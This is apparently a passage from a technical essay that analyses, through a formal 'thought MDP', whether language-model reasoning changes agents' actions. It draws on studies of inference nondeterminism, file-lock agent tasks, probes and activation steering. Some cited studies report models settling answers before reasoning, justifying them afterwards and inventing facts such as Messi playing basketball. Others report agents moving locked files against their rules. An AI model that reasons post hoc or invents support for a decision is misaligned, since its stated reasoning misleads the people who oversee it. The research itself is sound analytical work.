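| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

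A second draft is worth having even if it adds delay, but a third is worth having only if it adds none. The thought MDP allows only one thought state at a time, so to model several drafts, a designer would have to let that state hold them all.

The table also assumes that the agent can tell which draft is best. If it can't, extra drafts gain nothing. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in 58% of single attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. For 83% of problems, at least one of 32 attempts was right. A perfect judge could therefore raise accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, and an imperfect one would raise it by less. In *TDRM*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score other models' reasoning, to give more consistent scores from one step to the next. Using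 these as judges improved the results of picking the best of many attempts by up to 6.6%.

Hay and colleagues built their theory of simulations around random results. In their model, the state is the list of results so far, each computation subtracts $c$ from the agent's utility, and an agent that stops computing gets the highest estimated utility among its options. Suppose one option has a known utility of 0.5, and the other succeeds with an unknown frequency, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its estimated utility is also 0.5. A simulation of the second option is equally likely to succeed, which raises the estimate to 2/3, or fail, which lowers it to 1/3. The agent picks the second option after a success and the first after a failure, so its expected utility is 0.583 before subtracting $c$. The simulation is worth running if $c$ is less than 0.083.

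If the agent knew the result of the simulation in advance, its estimate would already take that result into account. Running the simulation would change nothing, and the agent would still lose $c$. A computation with a fixed result is therefore worthless in Hay and colleagues' model, where computations serve to give the agent information. In Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP, a thought with a fixed result can be very valuable because it changes what the agent will do.

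Bad luck also has different effects in the two models. After a failed simulation, the agent has a lower estimate of an option but knows more when it chooses, whereas an unlucky thought in a thought MDP makes the agent behave worse. A chain of thought can have either effect, since a model that works through a calculation may learn something it couldn't have predicted or may be misled by its own mistake.

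Random results also make the amount of thinking random. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an option succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the alternative succeeds half the time. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy is to keep simulating while the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. The average number of simulations is finite, but there is no maximum, because the results can keep cancelling out. *Learning to select computations* (2017) accordingly defines the value of a computation as the gain from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the penalties for all computations along the way.

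### Identical prompts, different outputs

Even the controller's "think more" should have a fixed result if the language model runs at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they began to differ on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 saying "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City".

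The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause isn't the one commonly given, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

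Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this matters. They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 next-token choices, 62 changed, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all choices. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, half of all texts would contain a change by about token 365. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found that 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place when the batch size changed.

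This affects reasoning models more because they write so much. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, using a common 16-bit number format. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation across the combinations was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,200 tokens for answer length. For a model of similar size that wasn't trained to reason at length, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems, but the differences in length are hard to dismiss. With 32-bit numbers, both kinds of variation disappeared on this test.

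Appending a token is still deterministic, since adding "Queens" to a given text always gives the same longer text. But the model's choice of token can vary with how busy the server is, whereas the policy in a thought MDP is supposed to depend only on the environment state and the thought state. Averaging over the load gives a slightly random policy, and the controller's version of the theorems then applies.

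However, the variation is less random than this suggests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64. They found variation with texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16, but none with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar case where a prompt's output changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. The model seems to switch between a few ways of doing the arithmetic.

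Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34%. These routines still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by restricting all the arithmetic to one standardised operation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained their model to leave larger gaps between its top two scores. This cut the share of answers that differed from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy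 by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Most agents run above temperature zero, where software draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that even this step is a fixed function of the generator's state, the model's weights, its context and the details of the arithmetic. Setting a seed fixes the generator's state, but users can't control how somebody else's server batches their requests, which can change the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a small shift in token probabilities, which exists at any temperature.

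For an agent that already samples its thoughts, a small shift like this usually matters little compared with the sampling. Training is an exception, because the software that generates the reasoning and the software that learns from it can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When the two computations matched exactly, training went smoothly without correction.

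### Reasoning in vectors

Some models reason without writing tokens. In "soft thinking", the model computes a probability $p_i$ for each token as usual, but instead of picking one, it feeds back an average of the vectors $e_i$ that represent all the tokens, weighted by probability:

$$s_t=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e_i$$

Apart from rounding, this makes the whole chain of thought a fixed function of the prompt. According to Koriagin and colleagues, this made early attempts to train soft thinking by reinforcement learning less successful than training with ordinary tokens, because the model couldn't try alternative lines of reasoning.

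Later methods add random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability before averaging. The training method assigns a probability to the resulting noisy scores, which fully determine the vector. In terms of the thought MDP, the noisy scores are the thought action. As with tokens, the randomness is in the choice of action, not in the transition, which is deterministic.

*Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) puts the randomness in the transition instead. Its model maps each thought, a continuous vector, to a probability distribution over possible next thoughts. The two descriptions are mathematically interchangeable, since any random transition can be rewritten as a fixed function of the state, the action and a random number. But an improvement step can select among randomly sampled actions, whereas it can only average over randomness in the transition.

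Koriagin and colleagues' own method also adds noise. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 86.2% of problems, compared with 85.2% for the best earlier soft-thinking method, but single attempts succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 61.4%. The added variety is therefore useful only if there is a way to compare the attempts and pick out a correct one.

### Contexts that forget

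A context can't grow forever, so a model can't keep appending each token to everything before it indefinitely. Aghajohari and colleagues designed a training method, Delethink, that deliberately discards earlier reasoning. The model reasons in chunks of, say, 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes all but the last part of the reasoning (half a chunk in their experiments), and the model continues from the original question and what remains.

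The transition at the boundary is still deterministic, because a given text and token always leave the same remainder. Assumption 1 therefore holds, but several things that are true of an ever-growing text no longer are:

- A thought can destroy information. If a useful intermediate result is about to leave the context, one more token may lower the value of the thought state. Theorem 5 allows for this, because it compares values and not amounts of text.
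- Different chains of thought can lead to the same state, if they differ only in the part that the software deletes.
- The agent can return to a thought state that it has been in before, which is impossible if the text only ever grows. An agent that always picks the most likely token could then go round in a circle forever.

However, a bounded context has only finitely many possible contents, so it meets the finiteness condition in the textbook proof that policy iteration converges for finite MDPs.

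On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink reasoned for up to 24,000 tokens and matched or surpassed one trained to keep its whole chain of thought. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to think for about 95,000 tokens on average would take 7 months of one GPU's time with Delethink and 27 without it. The model learns to write down what it will need before its earlier reasoning is cut. Larger models often did this without special training.

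If a harness replaces old reasoning with a summary sampled from a language model, the same thought in the same state can lead to different next states. One could count the summary's tokens as further thoughts, but only if the agent writes them as part of its own policy. If a separate model writes the summary, the transition is random for the agent, as it is for the controller that can only request more thinking.

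In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the AI company MiniMax avoids the question by moving the boundary. It counts only the language model's text generation as the agent, and everything else as the environment, including the software that manages the context. An action is one complete output, which may contain reasoning, a tool call, an instruction to rearrange the context, or all of these. The next state is

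$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{trans}}(s_t,a_t,o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the environment returns and $f_{\text{trans}}$ can be any function at all. It might append a message, cut the context down or rewrite the whole history, and the model need not know which.

This fits real harnesses much better than a rule that appends each thought to the context, but it leaves no separate thought state. The context is part of the environment state, so reasoning always changes the environment, even when no file or database changes. This matters little for MiniMax's training method, which learns from pairs of contexts and outputs and needs no formula for how one context leads to the next. The method can even train agents whose context management is hidden from the training software. A theorem about which thoughts an agent will select needs more structure than this method does.

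### What remains after the agent acts

In a thought MDP, the thought state stays the same when the agent acts, but many harnesses don't keep the agent's reasoning for the next step. In Beechey and colleagues' formal description of their phone agent, the next prompt is built only from the history of observations and executed commands, so the reasoning behind a command is lost once the parser has extracted the command. Some chat templates, the rules for turning a conversation into a single text, also delete the reasoning from earlier turns by default, as the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models does.

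This matters far more to Hanna and Corrado's theory than randomness does. Suppose that every environment action resets the thought state to $\tau_0$. The worth of an action is then

$$q_\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau_0)\right],$$

which no longer depends on the thought state in which the agent takes it. A thought can still change which action comes next, but if the agent takes action $a$ after $k$ thoughts, the whole sequence is worth $\gamma^k q_\pi(s,a)$. Taking $a$ immediately is worth $q_\pi(s,a)$, which is more whenever it is positive. An improvement step would therefore never prefer a thought, however bad the current policy is and whether the results of thoughts are fixed or random.

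In the corridor, if the thought state lasts, one thought in cell 5 corrects all five moves to the goal, and the agent learns to think in cells 1 to 8 in the first round. If the thought state resets, the thought corrects only one move, and the agent turns back in cell 6. In the first round, the agent learns only to step right in cell 9. It learns the same for cell 8 in the second round, and so on, until it reaches the optimal policy after nine rounds without ever learning to think.

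Language-model agents still reason when their reasoning disappears after each command, and the model can account for this if each step is a single token. Under Hanna and Corrado's definition, every token in a command is an environment action. The reasoning stays in the context until the command is complete, so a single thought can improve all the command's tokens, just as it improves all five moves in the corridor. If a plan covers several commands, the agent would have to work it out again before each one, or recover it from the commands it has already issued and their results.

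## Does the agent's action depend on what it has thought?

By Theorem 5, an agent that does the same thing in every thought state gains nothing by thinking. The thought MDP is therefore interesting for language models only if the text they have already written changes what they do next.

### Addition with the partial sums filled in

Hanna and Corrado tested this by asking eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers. In one set, 1,000 prompts ended after the equals sign, and in another, 1,000 prompts continued with the partial sums. For 1000 + 2000 + 3000 + 4000 + 5000, the extra text would be "3000 + 3000 + 4000 + 5000 = 6000 + 4000 + 5000 = 10000 + 5000 =", so the model only had to do the last addition.

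Accuracy rose for every model. Qwen2.5-7B went from 5% to 96% and Llama-2-7B from 0% to 49%. The smallest gain was for Tulu-2-7B, from 0.3% to 28.5%. Since a correct answer earns a reward of 1, accuracy estimates the value of a thought state, ignoring the discount.

However, the experimenters wrote the partial sums, which were always correct. The test therefore measures how much correct thoughts help a model that already has them, not whether the model would produce them. The last partial sum also leaves the model only one addition to do. The baseline is a little odd too, because without partial sums the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got only 0.9% right, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one got 7.2%. These low scores may partly reflect how a model responds to a sum presented on its own, not how well it adds.

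The condition $p_c\cdot p_1>p_0$ from Proposition 7 gives a rough estimate of how often a model must write correct partial sums on its own for thinking to help a learner. For Qwen2.5-7B, where $p_0$ is 0.05 and $p_1$ is 0.96, it must do so in more than about one attempt in nineteen. For Qwen2.5-3B, which went from 6.8% to 36.5%, the threshold is nearly one in five. Hanna and Corrado didn't measure how often this happens.

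The model also did not have to generate the supplied thought. If Qwen2.5-7B had to write it, in say 60 tokens, the thought would be worthwhile only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.95 per token.

### Writing new reasoning and keeping old reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies agents that write their own reasoning and then act on it. The agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end.

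The initial message lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it was but not whether it is now locked. The agent can use a turn to check a lock or work out its state from the history, which always stays in the prompt. An episode has at most eight turns. The locks change only after commands, so the world doesn't change while the agent thinks.

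Mouseli and Moayedi varied two things: whether the agent reasons before each command, and how much of its earlier text stays in the prompt. They counted attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder, and computed the share aimed at a locked file:

| Agent | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
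| Reasons | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasons | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasons | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in eight-turn episodes, writing new reasoning lowers the rate by 20.9 percentage points (22.8 − 1.9). Keeping the old reasoning lowers it by another 0.5 points (1.9 − 1.4), which is too small to distinguish from zero. The lower rate wasn't just due to caution, since the reasoning agents completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes, against 44% without reasoning, and checked locks about half as often.

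An agent can gain a lot from reasoning even if that reasoning disappears after every command. Qwen's chat templates remove it this way by default. The thought MDP can model this if each token is a step, because the reasoning then lasts until the command is complete.

Keeping old reasoning matters more in longer episodes. In episodes with sixteen turns and seven lock changes, it lowered the violation rate by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). Old reasoning also helps an agent that doesn't reason before its current action. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and had the model choose a command without reasoning. Restoring the old reasoning cut violations per 100 decisions from 5.25 to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this drop was due to caution, since Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files with the old reasoning and no new reasoning,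 compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without the old reasoning.

The 0.5-point figure also depends on the format. In a plain-text version of the task, Qwen3-8B mostly stopped reasoning when its history showed only bare commands. In that case, 87% of its turns had fewer than 20 characters of reasoning. Keeping the old reasoning in the history lowered violations from 17.7% to 7.6%, probably because it prompted the model to continue reasoning.

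### Notes that go out of date

An agent's earlier reasoning can also mislead it. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 decisions at which the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file's lock had flipped, which made moving the file a violation. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases when its earlier reasoning was in the prompt and in 10 when it was removed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the earlier reasoning made little difference (17 cases with it and 20 without).

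New reasoning helped but did not prevent every error. With its notes in the prompt, Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the file had been flipped at least once before, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. A repeat of the original test produced 26 errors, and numbering the announcements and stating that each was a separate event reduced them to 13. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file only once, and in 36 cases it checked the lock first.

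A thought that persists after the agent acts is harmless if it is a skill, like "go right" in the corridor, but a thought that records the state of the world can become false when the world changes.

### Dots, borrowed reasoning and a correct answer sheet

Reasoning gives a model both more tokens to compute with and text to read. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 prompts per model and filled the space before the command in five ways. The table shows violations out of attempts.

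| Before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning the model wrote for another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

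The table of locks contained all the information the models needed, but they often moved files that it listed as locked. Qwen3-8B also checked locks in only 18 of the 400 prompts, down from 155, and moved files about twice as often. Its violations per attempt fell, but its total violations rose from 21 to 32. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning works out the state of the locks and also connects that state to what the agent may do. The table supplies only the state. The comparison between the table and a model's own reasoning is not entirely even, because the reasoning often ends with a plan, which leaves the model little to decide.

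Dots do help on some other tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a simple addition task rose from 54% to about 72% when 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters came between the question and the answer. The same filler did not help when it came before the question. On systems of equations, Kimi K2.5 improved from 28.7% to 39.2% after writing 25 dots of its own, and to 45.8% after counting to 25.

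The kind of filler can greatly affect accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests of 17 kinds on four-digit multiplication, using Qwen3-235B. In one setting, the model got 90.6% right without filler. Fibonacci numbers added 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to almost zero. Across the tests, filler could raise accuracy above that of answering immediately, but not above that of ordinary reasoning.

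One possible reason that dots help with addition but not with locks is that they record no intermediate results. Dots give a model more room to compute things in parallel, but following a file through several changes is easier if the model writes down each result and continues from there. The models also differ greatly in size, so this isn't a clean comparison.

Hanna and Corrado's definition of thinking requires the policy to vary with the thought state, but the thought state doesn't have to mean anything. For example, a row of dots counts as thinking if it leads to better answers.

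### Reasoning written for a different world

The most direct way to test whether an agent's action depends on its reasoning is to hold the history fixed and swap the reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and had the model reason about each. They then gave the model the prompt with the locked file, together with its reasoning about the unlocked one.

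Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version, and in none when given the reasoning from the locked version. The swap had nearly its full possible effect, since the model moved the file in only 45 pairs when the file was unlocked and the reasoning was correct. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, moving the file in 41 of 104 pairs with the unlocked version's reasoning, whether or not the file was locked. When the reasoning stayed fixed, changing the history altered whether the file moved in at most two pairs.

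The agents seem to follow the plan more than the facts in it. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair.

A harder version, in which the file's lock flips once before the decision, gave mixed results. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated value, moving the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. Swapping the reasoning reversed the pattern again, to 39 locked and 4 unlocked. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B safer, cutting moves of a locked file from 98 to 7 of 303 pairs, but no better at seeing when a move was allowed, since it moved an unlocked file about as often without reasoning (13 pairs) as with it (12). Swapping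 the reasoning changed little for this model.

Mouseli and Moayedi name several limitations. The environment is small, the full history always stays in the prompt, and both models come from one developer. Old reasoning might be much more useful in a harness that trims observations. The comparison of runs with and without reasoning also doesn't control for computation, and in the test of outdated notes, the researchers had added most of the lock changes to saved episodes. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

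### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

There is good evidence that on some questions the model has its answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of two-choice question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations just before the reasoning. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

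The probe scored at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It scored 0.81 to 0.96 on the plausibility of sentences about sports, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped the models most on deduction. For instance, it raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 65% to 90% on deduction but left it at about 87% on anachronisms.

A model may still need its reasoning to reach a predictable answer, just as a careful person may need paper to add 17 and 25 even though anyone can predict they will get 42. Cox and colleagues therefore also interfered with the reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which is better evidence than predictability that the models didn't need the reasoning.

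But substituting reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half the answers about anachronisms, for every model. So the action still depends on the thought state, even in a task where the model is usually right without thinking. Good thoughts barely improve accuracy on such a task, but bad ones can lower it substantially.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But they kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tried, pushing seldom worked.

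In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut the reasoning off at various points and made the models answer. On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, early answers already tended to match the final ones. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, early answers were close to guesses and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU but 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

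Whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning can vary with the model as well as the question, because a large model may remember an answer that a small one has to work out. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could predict a model's answers to MMLU questions earlier in its reasoning when the model was larger.

The lock task is more like deduction, because Qwen3-8B did not have the correct answer before it reasoned. When a file's lock state had changed since it was last stated, the model's direct answers about whether the file was locked were worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.28. After reasoning, the AUC was 0.77.

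### Choosing whether to call a tool

Agents often have to decide whether to use a tool at all, and this choice seems closer to recall. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this choice before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9, for two reasoning models on two benchmarks. Many of these cases are probably easy, such as when no available tool fits the request.

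They then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. When its activations were pushed towards a tool call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

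Esakkiraja and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model decides first and justifies the decision afterwards, but their results don't quite show that the reasoning has no effect. The push continued while the model reasoned, and it flipped more choices with reasoning switched on than off (62% against 29% in one comparison). There would be no obvious reason for this difference if the reasoning had no effect. The push may influence the action partly by changing the reasoning.

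*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before it responds predict whether it will fail without a tool, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need, and telling them to reason about the choice first helped only partly. For Llama-3.1-8B, this instruction reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model wrote that it would call a tool but never issued a valid call.

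Thought and action aren't typically so completely disconnected. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents almost always carry out the decision they state. Larger gaps between the two appeared when a parser searched free text for the decision and picked up an option the agent had mentioned but rejected.

An agent that follows its reasoning will also follow bad reasoning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples in which an agent did worse with thinking on. In one, it did a computation incorrectly in its reasoning and never called the code tool that it used successfully with thinking off. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and didn't search for it.

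### Choosing where to move

Reasoning matters more when the agent has to choose a move in a maze. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door, and interrupted its reasoning to see which of four moves it favoured. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average before it settled, and in about half of the decisions it settled before the midpoint of the reasoning. In a thought MDP, any reasoning after that point would only delay the action, at least for an agent that always picks the move it favours.

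Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt. It mostly followed the reasoning text, as it did in the lock task.

A robot's actions can depend much less on its reasoning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes tests of DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes reasoning and then controls a simulated robot arm. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of its short action sequences, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%. But reversing the intended action in the text, for example from "grasp" to "release", shifted the gripper's approach by only 0.1 millimetres on average and didn't significantly change the success rate, despite training meant to make the actions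 depend on the reasoning. The policy does vary with the thought state, as the thought MDP requires, but correcting a mistake in the reasoning wouldn't reliably correct the robot's actions.

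## If the best policy never thinks, why do trained models keep thinking?

Proposition 4 implies that thinking should fade as training improves the policy, and in the corridor it disappears. Reinforcement learning has often had the opposite effect on language models. For instance, in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its thinking mode switched off. Its answers grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of phrases like "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13.

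The usual lack of a discount explains some of this, but the models that Ayoub and colleagues trained with one still reasoned.

The main reason seems to be that trained models don't always meet the assumption behind Proposition 4 that a policy can hold any action for any state, as a table can. A network computes each token in a limited number of steps, and for some problems that isn't enough unless it can read intermediate results it has already written.

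### Rearranging five cards

Suppose five cards lie in a row and a list of instructions rearranges them. The instruction 2-3-1-4-5 means that the card in position 2 goes first, the card in position 3 goes second, and so on.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2-3-1-4-5 | B C A D E |
| 1-2-4-5-3 | B C D E A |
| 3-1-2-4-5 | D B C E A |

Each row is easy to work out from the one before, but it is hard to read a long list of instructions and give the final row without writing anything in between. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs doesn't help the way it would with a sum.

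Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but it can use only what the layers below have computed. A transformer can process more than one instruction per layer by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, but a long enough list will still be too much for its layers. If the model writes down the current row, that row enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and the model can use all its layers again.

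Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote out the intermediate results solved it. In a third version, the researchers used the intermediate results as training targets but didn't let the models read them back. These models did much worse than those with a chain, so the benefit doesn't just come from a richer training signal.

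He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how far a single pass can get, using 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. Two-layer networks kept track of about 8 instructions, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Networks that wrote the current arrangement after every instruction were always right, even with 128 instructions. Replacing this text with filler reduced accuracy to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1 in 60).

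He and colleagues also trained some of these networks further by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer. On lists of 32 instructions, the networks scored 71% to 80% with their chains and again about 1 in 60 without them, so the training had not taught them to work out the answer internally.

### How much each written token adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it can write before answering. For an input of length $n$:

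| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more; they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the card problem |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The gap between the first and third rows depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$. The positive results also assume a slightly idealised transformer. Li and colleagues prove their corresponding theorem with a simple construction in which each token records the output of one gate of a circuit, so a chain of $T$ tokens can carry out any computation with $T$ gates.

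These results concern very long inputs. To put a number on actual models, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the longest sequence of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, with $T$ tokens in its context, this is at most

$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T,$$

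or 11,662 at the maximum context length. Doubling the context adds only 20 operations to the sequence, whereas each written token allows another full pass. The figure is an upper bound, and it doesn't mean that the model can take 11,000 steps of reasoning in its head. Adding up a few thousand numbers inside one layer already takes about a dozen operations in sequence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to exclude lookup tables from their definition. A circuit that stores the answer to every input can be shallow, but its size grows exponentially with input length. For 128 card instructions with 60 choices each, the table would need more than $10^{227}$ rows. The optimal policy in Proposition 4 can be such a table.

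More training doesn't remove the limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar measure that depends on the model's design and how it runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it. Across models with public weights, the measure closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

In practice, models often need their reasoning long before they reach this limit. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the 60-arrangement problem in words. With only four instructions, it was right 62% of the time after reasoning and at most 3% of the time without. A two-layer network can learn to track eight instructions, so Qwen3-32B probably doesn't fail for lack of depth. It did equally badly without reasoning on a version where the order of the instructions doesn't matter. It probably never learned to do such problems in a single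 pass, and more training might change that.

The proposition needs only a small repair. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a given network can carry out. The best policy in $\Pi$ thinks for $k$ steps whenever this is worth more, after discounting, than the best it can do by acting at once. In the card problem with 128 instructions, a network that is too shallow succeeds 1 time in 60 if it answers immediately and always succeeds after 128 tokens of reasoning. It should reason if

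$$\gamma^{128}>\tfrac{1}{60},$$

which holds for $\gamma$ above about 0.969. With the corridor's $\gamma=0.9$, it should guess.

### A switch or a calculation

A thought in the corridor switches the agent between skills it already has, while a thought in the card problem is part of a calculation that the network needs to get the answer.

The card problem can also fit Hanna and Corrado's description of thinking as a choice among sub-policies. The agent has 60 sub-policies, one to announce each possible final arrangement, and uses its chain of thought to select the right one. The selection is then the only hard part. An agent that switches at random has a good chance of finding the better of two thought states, but is unlikely to find the one correct arrangement out of 60.

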